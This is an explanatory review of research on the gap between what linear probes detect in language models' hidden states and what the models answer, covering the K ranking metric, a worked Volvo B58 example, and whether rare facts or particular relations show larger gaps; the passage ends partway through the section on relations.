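# Which facts show the largest gap between a language model's internal scores and its generated answers

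## How is the gap measured for a single fact?

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Hidden knowledge is information about a fact that a measurement inside the model can detect but the model's output does not reveal. For example, a model may name the wrong author when asked who wrote a certain novel. It may never have learned the right one, but sometimes researchers can tell the right author from the wrong one using the numbers the network computes while it processes the question together with each proposed answer.

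If a model stores facts that it fails to use, developers could make it more accurate by extracting those facts better, without teaching it anything new. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) also raises the safety concern that information a model has not yet disclosed may surface unexpectedly.

There are two competing explanations for why the gap is larger for some facts than for others. One is that hidden knowledge occurs mainly in facts that were rare in the training data. The other is that it occurs where a popular but wrong association displaces the right answer. Some researchers take measurements inside the network, which requires access to its weights, so they have worked mostly with small open models. Others test only what a model generates, and their results also cover frontier models, the most capable commercial systems. Comparing facts requires a number for the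 gap on each one, which Gekhman and colleagues define precisely.

### Facts, probabilities and hidden states

Each fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as ("France", capital, "Paris"). The relation is the type of link between the other two. A template turns the subject and relation into a question, and the object is the gold answer, the one the dataset lists as correct.

At every step the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of these step-by-step probabilities over the answer's *n* tokens:

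$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable answer overall. Suppose a wrong name begins with a token of probability 0.6 and continues, at best, with one of 0.5, while the right name begins with a token of 0.4 and continues with one of 0.9. The right name is more probable overall, at 0.36 against 0.30, but greedy decoding misses it because the wrong name has the more probable first token.

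The network passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers and converts it into a probability, here the probability that a proposed answer is correct. Because a weighted sum can compute little, a linear probe succeeds only where the network has already encoded the relevant information in a simple form.

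### From one answer to a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact as the ability to score correct answers above incorrect ones, across all plausible answers. A simpler test would be to ask the model a question and grade its reply, but the reply can change with the phrasing of the question and the decoding method, and greedy decoding can miss an answer to which the model gives a higher probability. A single correct reply, such as "NYC", also doesn't show whether the model would also score "New York City" as correct.

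For one question, take every pair that consists of a correct answer *a* and a plausible incorrect answer *ã*, and call the set of these pairs Ω. Plausible means that the answer has the right type: a city for a question about a capital, a person for a question about a spouse. Given a function *S* that scores answers,

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big(S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big)$$

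The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. K for the fact is the average of this fraction over all phrasings of the question. K* is a stricter measure that equals 1 if K = 1 and 0 otherwise.

Nothing in the formula fixes where the scores come from, and this is what allows the same yardstick to measure the inside and the outside of a model. An external score may use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues compute three:

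- the answer probability P(a | q), as above;
- its length-normalised form, P(a | q) raised to the power 1/n, which removes the penalty that long answers incur from multiplying more numbers below 1;
- P(True), for which they show the model the question with a proposed answer, offer it the options A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", and take the probability of A relative to B.

The first two measure how readily the model would produce an answer, and the third measures how readily it would approve one. The internal score is the output of a linear probe on the model's hidden state for the question and answer together.

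By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the average K under some internal score exceeds the average K under every external score by more than a small margin. One good probe is enough for the internal score, but it has to beat all possible functions of the output probabilities, and any study can try only a few of these. A better external score could therefore always shrink a reported gap.

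### The Volvo B58, pair by pair

Gekhman and colleagues report how Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scores candidate answers to the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, and the gold answer is "Volvo Buses", but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates include two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

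| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
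| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

By answer probability, "Volvo" ranks above "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" but below "BMW". "Volvo Buses" ranks last and wins no pairs, so the total is three wins out of eight.

Length normalisation lowers K to 2/8. "Volvo" beats only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", because "BMW Group" now scores higher than it does, 0.114 to 0.110. The correction helps the longer answer more, and here that answer is wrong. "Volvo Buses" still wins no comparisons.

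P(True) gives a different result. "Volvo Buses" scores higher than "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" but ties with "BMW Group" at 0.980, and "Volvo" scores higher than "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". These five wins give a K of 5/8. If "Volvo Buses" had scored higher than "BMW Group" instead of tying, K would have been 6/8.

The probe scores both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so it ranks all eight pairs correctly. K* is therefore 1 for the probe and 0 for each external score.

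Ordering these six answers at random would give K = 1/2 on average. The answer probability does worse than that, so something biases the model towards BMW. Random ordering would also produce a perfect ranking once in fifteen attempts, so a single question is not enough to rely on. The result also depends on which candidate answers are listed. With only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four scores would have agreed. Three of the four wrong answers are versions of the same BMW confusion, which therefore accounts for six of the eight pairs.

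### The gap depends on the external score

For the fact about this bus, K is 0.375 higher for the probe than for P(True), 0.625 higher than for the answer probability and 0.75 higher than for the length-normalised answer probability. The gap for the same model and fact can therefore double, depending on which score the probe is compared with.

The loosest comparison is between the probe and the single answer the model generates. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* introduces a measure called Hits@k after finding that the correct answer is often among the high-probability candidates in a model's output even when the model generates a different one. This knowledge is missing from the reply, but anyone with access to the output probabilities can find it, so it does not count as hidden in the sense of *Inside-Out*.

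In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) whether a conclusion followed from given premises. It answered YES in all 1,200 trials, although the correct answer was NO in half of them. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, where AUROC is the chance that a random valid conclusion scores above a random invalid one and 0.5 is guessing. Most of this information was also available without a probe, because the difference between the model's raw output scores for YES and NO had an AUROC of 0.887. Those scores ranked the conclusions well, but the threshold for answering YES was in the wrong place, and correcting it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's lead over the output score was 0.076, and it shrank to 0.008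 in a model with 8 billion parameters.

The result is a serious warning about studies that compare probes with replies, but it applies less directly to *Inside-Out*. K depends only on the order of the candidates, and a constant bias towards YES moves every candidate for a question by the same amount, so their order does not change. P(True) is also the same sort of quantity as the YES–NO difference, so Gekhman and colleagues had already compared their probe with the strong baseline. The tasks differ as well. Villuri and colleagues gave the model all the necessary premises, so it had nothing to recall, and they leave open whether their ordering of scores holds on natural tasks.

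Another concern is that the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the three external scores used none. A function of the output probabilities fitted to the same labels would also be an external score under the definition, and it might close part of the gap.

### Three models, 1,700 questions

Gekhman and colleagues applied the measure to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions and answers built from triplets in the Wikidata knowledge base. The researchers chose four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author) because their answers are hard to guess and have one clear value. A model can often guess a person's profession correctly because a few professions are so common, but this doesn't work for spouses. After filtering, about 1,700 test questions remained for each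 model.

For every question, the researchers generated one answer greedily and sampled 1,000 more. They wanted wrong answers that the model was likely to give, because a random person's name would be too easy to rank below the correct spouse. When the samples did not include the gold answer, which happened for 64% of questions on average, they added it manually. Answer probability almost never ranks the answers to these questions perfectly, because an answer missing from 1,000 samples is rarely more probable than every wrong answer that was sampled. The gold answer can still rank above some of them, and adding it raised the average K under answer probability. Almost all of that increase came from questions where the model had sampled no correct answer and K had therefore been zero. P(True) does not depend on how readily the model generates an answer, so it is a fairer comparison for the probe.

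A separate language model, Qwen2.5-14B, graded each sampled answer against the gold one. The researchers labelled 1,080 answers themselves and estimated from these that the grader was more than 99% accurate. Plain string matching would have recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation, because models word names in many ways. Grading errors have little effect on K, but a single wrong label can change K* from 1 to 0. The study used one phrasing per question to save computation, and it dropped the roughly 8% of questions for which every sampled answer was correct. The remaining questions were hard, and greedy decoding answered about 21% of them correctly.

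Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, which they took as a sign that it mostly knew the facts. Each question contributed two examples, the correct greedy answer and an incorrect answer sampled at a high temperature. The usual method is to label a model's answers to many questions as right or wrong. Most of the right answers then come from questions that the model knows, and most of the wrong ones from questions that it does not, so the probe may learn to recognise familiar questions instead of correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether the usual method would have done worse.

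The correct example in every training pair is also the model's greedy answer, and greedy answers tend to have a high probability. A probe could therefore learn to measure probability rather than correctness. It would then rank candidates much as P(a | q) does, so comparing the two rankings helps check for this problem. In the bus example, the probe ranked first an answer whose probability was close to zero.

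The probe had a higher average K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. The relative gap averaged 40%. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which leaves Mistral just under 50%. P(True) was the best external score every time, and Llama's gap was small because of it. Llama's other two external scores trailed the probe by considerably more. If Gekhman and colleagues had compared the probe only with the answer probability, they would have reported much more hidden knowledge for Llama. None of the three models has more than 9 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the much larger systems in use at the end of 2026.

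### Relative and absolute gaps

All these percentages are relative gaps, which divide the probe's lead by the K of the best external score. The absolute gap is the internal K minus the external K, and the two measures can rank the same facts in opposite orders. Suppose the external K is 0.20 and the internal K is 0.40 for one group of facts, and they are 0.60 and 0.90 for another. The first group has the larger relative gap (100% against 50%) but the smaller absolute gap (0.20 against 0.30).

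Such reversals occur in real data. Gekhman and colleagues also let the probe choose the final answer from the 1,000 samples. Compared with greedy decoding, this raised accuracy from 22.1% to 25.4% for Llama and from 18.8% to 22.0% for Mistral. Llama gained slightly more in percentage points (3.3 against 3.2), but Mistral gained more in relative terms (17.0% against 14.9%) because it started lower. Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, gained least by either measure, from 22.7% to 23.7%. A probe can raise K by correctly ranking a gold answer that the researchers inserted by hand, or by correctly ordering pairs far below the top of the list, but neither helps it pick one answer from the samples.

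External K also limits how large the relative gap can be. K cannot exceed 1, so a group of facts with an external K of 0.9 can show a relative gap of at most 11%, while a group at 0.3 can reach 233%. For a single question with an external K of zero, the relative gap is undefined. The relative gap can therefore be much larger for facts that a model expresses badly, which are likely to be the rare and difficult ones. Evidence that hidden knowledge concentrates in such facts should include absolute gaps as well as relative ones, because dividing by a small external K may account for part of the effect.

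### Ranking within one question, classifying across many

Much of the work on probes pools answers to many questions, trains a probe to separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones, and reports the AUROC over the whole pool. Both K and AUROC count correctly ordered pairs, but K compares answers to the same question, whereas most pairs in a pooled AUROC combine answers to different questions.

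Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, illustrate the consequence with a thought experiment. A model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and a confidence score assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated, meaning its values match the actual success rates. With equal numbers of easy and hard answers and ties counted as half, its pooled AUROC is 0.95. But it never ranks a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question, so K is zero for every question.

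To measure what the pooled figure misses, they define within-question discrimination. For a confidence score *c*, with R⁺ and R⁻ as the sets of correct and incorrect responses to question *q*, it is

$$\mathrm{WQD}(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q} \sum_{r \in R_q^{+}} \sum_{r' \in R_q^{-}} \mathbb{1}\big(c(r) > c(r')\big), \qquad N = \sum_q |R_q^{+}|\,|R_q^{-}|$$

Within-question discrimination is closely related to K, but it counts every pair equally, so questions with many pairs dominate, whereas the average K counts every question equally. In tests of nine open models on four benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, calibration error and within-question discrimination favored different methods. Having the model state 0 or 1 as its confidence gave the lowest calibration error of the four methods after rescaling, 0.005, but also the lowest within-question discrimination, 52.2%, barely above chance. P(True)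 had the best discrimination, 62.3%, with a calibration error of 0.030.

The Volvo example shows the reverse case. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but its highest score, for "Volvo Buses", is only 0.465. A classifier that accepted answers scoring above 0.5 would reject all six candidates, and in a pooled evaluation a wrong answer to another question could easily outscore the right answer to this one.

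A high pooled AUROC can therefore come from a probe that has learned which questions are hard. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) divides the information in a hidden state into a public part and a private part. Any model could extract the public part, such as the question's topic and the types of entity in it. The private part is specific to the model, such as whether it retrieved something from memory. If a probe predicts errors from the public part alone, its success is not evidence of hidden knowledge. Ranking the answers to one question removes this shortcut because the question is the same for every candidate, but the probe can still use clues in the answers, such as the fame of the person or company they name.

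### A behavioural alternative

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use only generated answers, because outsiders can't access the hidden states of most frontier models. In their benchmark, WikiProfile, a fact counts as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the text that preceded it in its source. They then look for encoded facts that the model fails to recall when it answers questions without that text.

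This test uses the model's output in both halves and changes the prompt between them, whereas K compares an internal score with an external one for the same question. The two approaches can disagree about a fact in either direction. A fact can be encoded without being hidden if the model fails to answer the question but P(True) ranks every correct answer first. A probe may also rank the candidates perfectly for a fact that the model cannot complete even when given the source text. The share of encoded facts that a model fails to recall is based on a count of facts and cannot be converted into a relative gap in K.

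## Do rarely seen facts show a larger gap?

Language models answer questions about obscure people and places less accurately than questions about famous ones. Facts about rarely mentioned entities are called long-tail facts, after the shape of the frequency curve, in which a few entities appear very often and a huge number appear rarely. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) counted training documents to estimate how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) introduced PopQA, a set of questions about roughly 11,000 entities. It found that models did better on subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more visitors.

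Most researchers took errors on long-tail facts to mean that the knowledge was missing, either because the model had seen the fact too seldom to store it or because it lacked the capacity. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on fetching documents to answer long-tail questions, still cites Kandpal and colleagues for the finding that even scaled-up models struggle to memorise such facts. If the knowledge is missing, long-tail facts should show little or no gap between internal scores and generated answers, because a probe would have nothing to find. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, because a model gives a wrong answer whether it never stored the fact or stored it but can't retrieve it.

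### Separating storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile to tell these two cases apart. They took the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini-2.5-Pro pick out entities that the preceding text pointed to but did not reveal, then write questions about each one. They dropped a fact if a web search found more than one possible answer to any of its questions, which left 2,150 facts.

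Each fact has ten questions. The article on Love and Money, a Scottish band, relates that three former members of the group Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. WikiProfile turns this into:

- two encoding questions, one that gives the model the article's text up to the word "bassist" and has it continue, and one that gives the same text but ends by asking for the bassist's name;
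- four recall questions without the article's text, two asking for the bassist and two asking for the band, each once in the article's wording and once in everyday wording;
- four multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

A model answers every question eight times at temperature 1, and a grader marks the answers. The grade g(q) is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out the few that are only partly right or impossible to judge. With E as the set of two encoding questions for a fact *f* and Q as the set of four recall questions, the definitions are:

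$$f \text{ is encoded} \iff \exists\, q \in E_f : g(q) > 0.5$$

$$f \text{ is known} \iff \forall\, q \in Q_f : g(q) > 0.5$$

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded after at least one success out of two, but as known only after four out of four. They reason that reproducing a fact in any one context proves that the model has stored it, whereas a model that knows the fact should still get it right when the wording changes. They switch thinking off in the encoding test so that the model cannot work out the answer from other facts.

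The study tested 13 models, from a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded their roughly 4.5 million answers, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160. To compare rare with popular facts, the study ranked the source pages by visits between February 2023 and June 2025 and used the bottom 20% for rare facts and the top 20% for popular ones.

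### Rare and popular facts in Gemini-3-Pro

Calderon and colleagues report the first two rows of this table for Gemini-3-Pro. The other three follow by multiplication.

| | Least-visited 20% | Most-visited 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Directly recalled, among encoded facts | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Not encoded, among all facts | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoded but not directly recalled, among all facts | 34.7% | 15.3% |
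| Encoded and directly recalled, among all facts | 59.8% | 84.2% |

The model has encoded but does not directly recall about 35% of rare facts (0.945 × (1 − 0.633)) and about 15% of popular facts (0.995 × (1 − 0.846)). It directly recalls 24 percentage points fewer of the rare facts than of the popular ones. Facts it has not encoded account for 5 of those points, and facts it has encoded but does not directly recall account for the other 19.

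The older interpretation therefore explains only about a fifth of this model's disadvantage on rare facts. The pattern is the same in all the frontier models in the study, and the difference in recall between popular and rare facts often exceeds 25 points. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If each group contains a fifth of the 2,150 facts, or about 430, the sampling error on Gemini-3-Pro's 21-point difference is roughly 6 points either way.

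### Small models often lack the fact altogether

The balance between missing and unrecalled facts changes with the size of the model. These are shares of all WikiProfile facts, rare and popular together, derived from the results that Calderon and colleagues list for each model:

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not directly recalled | Directly recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.7% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
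| Gemma 3 4B | 57.1% | 32.5% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.2% | 40.2% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.6% | 40.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.7% | 33.7% | 61.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.9% | 25.8% | 72.2% |

The share of facts that are encoded but not recalled (the middle column) rises and then falls as models get larger. The smallest model encodes few facts, and the largest recalls most of the facts it encodes.

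In 10 of the 13 models, popular and rare facts differ much more in recall than in encoding. The exceptions are the three smallest Gemma models, which often have not encoded the rare facts at all. Such a model could even show a larger gap for popular facts. Suppose it encodes 30% of rare facts and recalls a fifth of those, while it encodes 70% of popular facts and recalls half of those. It then encodes but fails to recall 24% of the rare facts and 35% of the popular ones, even though its recall is worse for rare facts.

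This matters for hidden knowledge because Gekhman and colleagues measured K in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, between Gemma 3 4B and 12B in size. The 35% and 15% for Gemini-3-Pro are therefore a poor guide to what a probe would find in Llama-3-8B. If a model has stored nothing about a fact, a probe can rank the right answer first only by luck or from clues in the answers themselves.

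The recall comparison is also harder to interpret for small models because it includes only encoded facts. Gemini-3-Pro has encoded nearly all the facts, so this restriction excludes very few. A small model encodes a minority of the rare facts, probably the easier ones or those that other websites repeat, and its recall rate for "rare facts" describes only that minority.

### How far the definitions produce the result

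A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one encoding question, but as known only if it passes all four recall questions, so the two rates would differ even if the article's text didn't help the model. Suppose a hypothetical model passes each of the six questions independently, with probability 0.89 for rare facts and 0.96 for popular ones. It would pass at least one encoding question for 98.8% of rare facts and 99.8% of popular ones, but all four recall questions for only 62.7% and 84.9%. These numbers are close to Gemini-3-Pro's, although the hypothetical model is no worse at recall questions than at encoding questions. It is slightly less reliable on rare facts, and requiring four successes magnifies that difference.

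A model that answers one wording of a question will usually answer the other, so real answers are not independent. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 comparisons. It is more plausible that answers are independent when a fact is asked about in two directions. GPT-5 recalls about 65% of its encoded facts in both directions, compared with the 61% expected if it failed independently in each direction at its observed rates.

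A rough correction is therefore possible for Gemini-3-Pro if we assume that the two wordings succeed or fail together and that the two directions fail independently and equally often. In any one direction, the model then fails to recall about 20% of its encoded rare facts and 8% of its encoded popular ones. The difference shrinks from 21 points to 12, but the failure rate for rare facts is still two and a half times the rate for popular ones. So the strict definition inflates the gap but does not explain why it is larger for rare facts. Success rates for single questions, split by popularity, would show how large the effect is.

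The claim that rarity harms recall more than encoding is also less certain than it looks. Rare and popular facts differ by 21 points in recall and 5 in encoding, but encoding is so close to 100% that there was little room for a larger difference. The order reverses if we use ratios, because rare facts are 11 times as likely as popular ones not to be encoded, and 2.3 times as likely to be encoded but not recalled. The factor of 11 is uncertain, since it rests on about two popular facts (0.5% of 430). Still, as with K, the result depends on whether we compare differences or ratios.

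### Could the model be guessing from the context?

The text before the answer has a median length of 100 words and may let a model guess a fact it never stored. For example, a page about a Scottish rock band of the 1980s narrows down the likely names of its bassist. Such guesses would make rare facts look encoded when they are not.

Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent guessing by rejecting answers that were easy to predict from the text. Two of their results also suggest that guessing is limited. Given the same passages, Gemma 3 1B completed only 14.3% of the facts, so the context alone rarely reveals the answer, though a larger model may guess better. Thinking before answering also helps models recall facts they otherwise miss, and it does so far more often for encoded facts than for unencoded ones. That would be odd if the encoding test mostly detected lucky guesses.

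The share of facts encoded but not recalled would be the same for rare and popular facts only if Gemini-3-Pro had guessed 19% of all the rare facts, or about one in five of those it appeared to have encoded. This assumes that it recalled none of the guessed facts without the context and guessed none of the popular ones. If it had guessed 10% of the rare facts, the share would still be 25% for rare facts and 15% for popular ones. Passages written after a model's training ended would give a direct estimate of how often it guesses, because it can complete new facts only by guessing.

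A flawed question can look like a recall failure, because the model completes the passage correctly but its answer is marked wrong. Calderon and colleagues inspected the 237 facts on which four frontier models all failed at least one question, and removed 43. They also checked 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, and found 3 errors. Errors at that rate cannot explain a 19-point difference, even if most of them are in questions about obscure pages.

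Differences in subject matter are harder to rule out. Rarely visited pages may more often be about villages and minor officials, and popular pages about films and athletes. Calderon and colleagues checked their finding on reverse questions separately for each type of answer, but report no such check for popularity. Part of the apparent effect of rarity could therefore come from the kind of fact.

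### Page views are a loose measure of rarity

The hypothesis concerns how often a fact appeared in training text, which outsiders can't count for a commercial model. Page views measure visits to a whole article, so the name of a famous actor's primary school counts as popular even though few texts mention it. Calderon and colleagues regard page views as an imperfect stand-in and expect a more direct measure to strengthen the trend.

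*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) compared several measures. The researchers linked every mention of an entity in English Wikipedia to that entity's unique identifier, then trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on the text. The links cover indirect mentions such as "the team" and distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team. For any PopQA question, the researchers could then count the training passages that mentioned the subject, the answer, or both.

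Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer tracked the model's accuracy best, ahead of page views for either entity and passage counts for either one alone. The same held for models trained on much broader data. Studies that use page views to measure frequency will therefore tend to understate its relation to accuracy, as Calderon and colleagues suspected. But Gottesman and colleagues measured only whether the models answered correctly, so their results don't show whether facts with few joint mentions are missing from the model or just hard for it to recall.

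Their results are consistent with small models lacking the rare facts. Increasing model size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved accuracy on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but had little effect on facts with fewer shared passages. One of their models correctly answered 66% of questions about pairs that often appeared together, but only 7.4% of PopQA as a whole, because most facts in that dataset are rare. Frequency was not the only factor, however. Between checkpoints, the 1-billion-parameter model learned some facts that had appeared in only 1 to 10 passages and forgot some that had appeared in more than 1,000.

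Popularity can also be measured for a fact's answer instead of its subject. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, count how many other facts in a large graph point to the same answer. This count correlates positively with page views and with how often the name appears in Wikipedia. The team fine-tuned four open models on altered facts and checked which correct answers became wrong as a side effect. Facts with well-connected answers were more likely to become wrong. So popularity doesn't protect a fact from every kind of error, and a result for popular subjects may not apply to popular answers.

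### Errors on facts the model has shown it knows

An earlier study, *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024), found a much weaker connection with popularity. Jiang, Qi and colleagues looked for facts that a model gets right under one wording and wrong under another. They wrote up to four prompts for each relation in an existing dataset of triplets, more than 30,000 in total, and gave them to Llama-2-7B-chat. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". When asked what Barrow's professional field was, it answered that this was not clear from the biographical information.

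Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 such errors by the subject's page views and by type: a wrong entity, an expression of uncertainty, or something irrelevant. Wrong entities made up between 52% and 55% of the errors at every level of popularity, so popularity does not change what kind of error the model makes. The sample can't be used to compare how common errors are at each level, because it included about 50 errors from each of the four levels regardless of their error rates.

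They examined the rate itself by comparing subject popularity with average success over all four prompts. Their main text reports a weak correlation, with more errors on less popular subjects, but their appendix reports no significant relation. Either way, the effect is far smaller than the 21 points for Gemini-3-Pro.

The choice of relations may explain part of the difference. The dataset includes native language, country of citizenship, continent and official language, which a model can often guess from a name. For example, an obscure person with a French name probably speaks French. Guessable answers raise accuracy on rare subjects and hide the effect of never having learned the fact, which is why Gekhman and colleagues avoided such relations. The model is also of a size at which rare facts are often missing, and all four prompts test the facts in the same direction. The study is weak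 evidence against an effect of rarity, but it shows that the effect is not equally visible in every dataset.

Jiang and colleagues also looked inside the model, which WikiProfile does not do. They used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into a ranking of possible next tokens, as if that layer were the last. The first token of the right answer ranked first in 78% of cases when the model answered correctly, and in 31% when it failed on a fact that it had answered correctly under another wording. These percentages are averages over relations, at the layer where the token ranked first most often.

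So in most of these failures, the right answer never ranked first at any intermediate layer, although the model had demonstrably stored it. Facts that are encoded but not recalled may therefore not count as hidden knowledge, because a fact can be stored in the model's weights without showing up in the hidden states that a given question produces. However, the logit lens is cruder than a trained probe, and it tests for an answer that the model would produce unaided, whereas the probe in *Inside-Out* scores a proposed answer. The probe might succeed in some cases where the lens fails.

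### What a model's reading of a name predicts

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) compared hidden states and popularity directly. Their probe, KEEN, uses a model's hidden states for the name of a person or thing to predict what fraction of questions about it the model will answer correctly. They took 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with an average of 5.3 questions each. For each subject, they ran the phrase "This document describes" followed by the name through the model and averaged the hidden states from three layers about three quarters of the way through the network. They then trained a linear probe on these averages.

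Across six models with up to 13 billion parameters, the probe's predictions had correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for page views. Squaring these correlations shows that the probe explains 34% to 46% of the variation in accuracy between subjects, while page views explain 6% to 10%. In LLaMA2 7B the correlations were 0.64 and 0.27, so the probe must explain at least 34% of the total variation in addition to what page views explain, however much the two overlap.

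This lead probably overstates how much information hidden states add beyond popularity. Page views are extremely uneven, with a few subjects attracting millions, while accuracy can't exceed 1, so the correlation between the raw numbers and accuracy is bound to be low. When Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of page views in a separate test on biographies by Vicuna 13B, the correlation between popularity and factual accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.65, nearly level with the probe's 0.66. The probe stayed ahead in all the question-answering tests. A count of joint mentions might have come closer still, but none was available for these models.

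KEEN predicts how well a model will answer, so a high correlation means that the model's internal state agrees with its answers. A gap would appear as subjects for which the probe predicts more correct answers than the model gives. Gottesman and Geva find that the probe's predictions tend to be too high for subjects on which the model does badly, and too low for those on which it does well. Any imperfect predictor fitted in this way pulls its estimates towards the average, so this pattern doesn't show that the model contains knowledge missing from its answers about its worst subjects. For Pythia 12B, average accuracy is about 0.35 and the correlation is 0.64. For a subject on which the model gets nothing right, a well-fitted predictor would give about 0.35 × (1 − 0.64²), or 0.21, even without any such knowledge.

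The same study contains a better case of a real gap. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time and then tested it on others. They selected 85 of those other subjects whose average accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24 while their KEEN score had barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.49. When they took the hidden states for the subject's name from an intermediate layer and inserted them just before the end of the network, skipping most of the later layers, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The model still had the information, but its later layers had kept it from being used in the answers. However, fine-tuning caused this gap, and the model had previously answered questions about these subjects fairly well, so the result doesn't support the idea that rarity hides knowledge.

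KEEN also scores whole subjects rather than single facts. It might predict that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly without indicating which ones, so it cannot replace K.

### No comparison of K by popularity

A limited literature search found no study that splits K, or any other measure of the gap between a probe and a model's generated answers, by popularity. Gekhman and colleagues report K by model and by relation. The claim that hidden knowledge is concentrated in rare facts therefore rests on behavioural tests, and extending it to internal scores is an inference.

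Two studies come close to answering this question. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, trained probes on three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using 4,000 PopQA questions. They collected one greedy answer and five samples for each question. They then tested whether the hidden state just before the answer could separate wrong greedy answers where at least one sample was correct from those where none was. They grouped the questions by the model's answers, not by the popularity of the subject. PopQA includes page views for every subject and answer, so the same data could also be split by popularity.

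*Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) compares what a model retrieves internally when the same question is worded in different ways. It finds less similarity for highly popular questions than for unpopular ones. The comparison measures consistency and doesn't check whether the retrieved information is right, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's internal processing is always more orderly for well-known subjects.

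A proper test would compute K for rare and popular facts within the same relation and report both the absolute and the relative gap. It would need open-weight models that have stored a fair number of rare facts. *LMEnt* provides exact counts of joint mentions in its models' training data, but those models reach 7.4% accuracy on PopQA, so they may hold too few rare facts for a probe to find. Gemma 3 27B is more promising because it has open weights and encodes about three quarters of WikiProfile's facts, but researchers would have to estimate how popular each fact is from page views or counts from public text.

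## Which relations, and which direction of asking, show the largest gap?

Gekhman and colleagues split K by relation (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author), though no study seems to have split it by popularity. Their probe scored highest on both K and K* for every combination of model and relation, so the hidden knowledge they report doesn't come from a single unusual relation.

Their results don't support a ranking of the four relations, though, because none of their tests compares one relation with another. For each test, they took the questions for one model and one relation, shuffled them, split them into 50 groups of about nine, and compared the probe with the best external score in each group.

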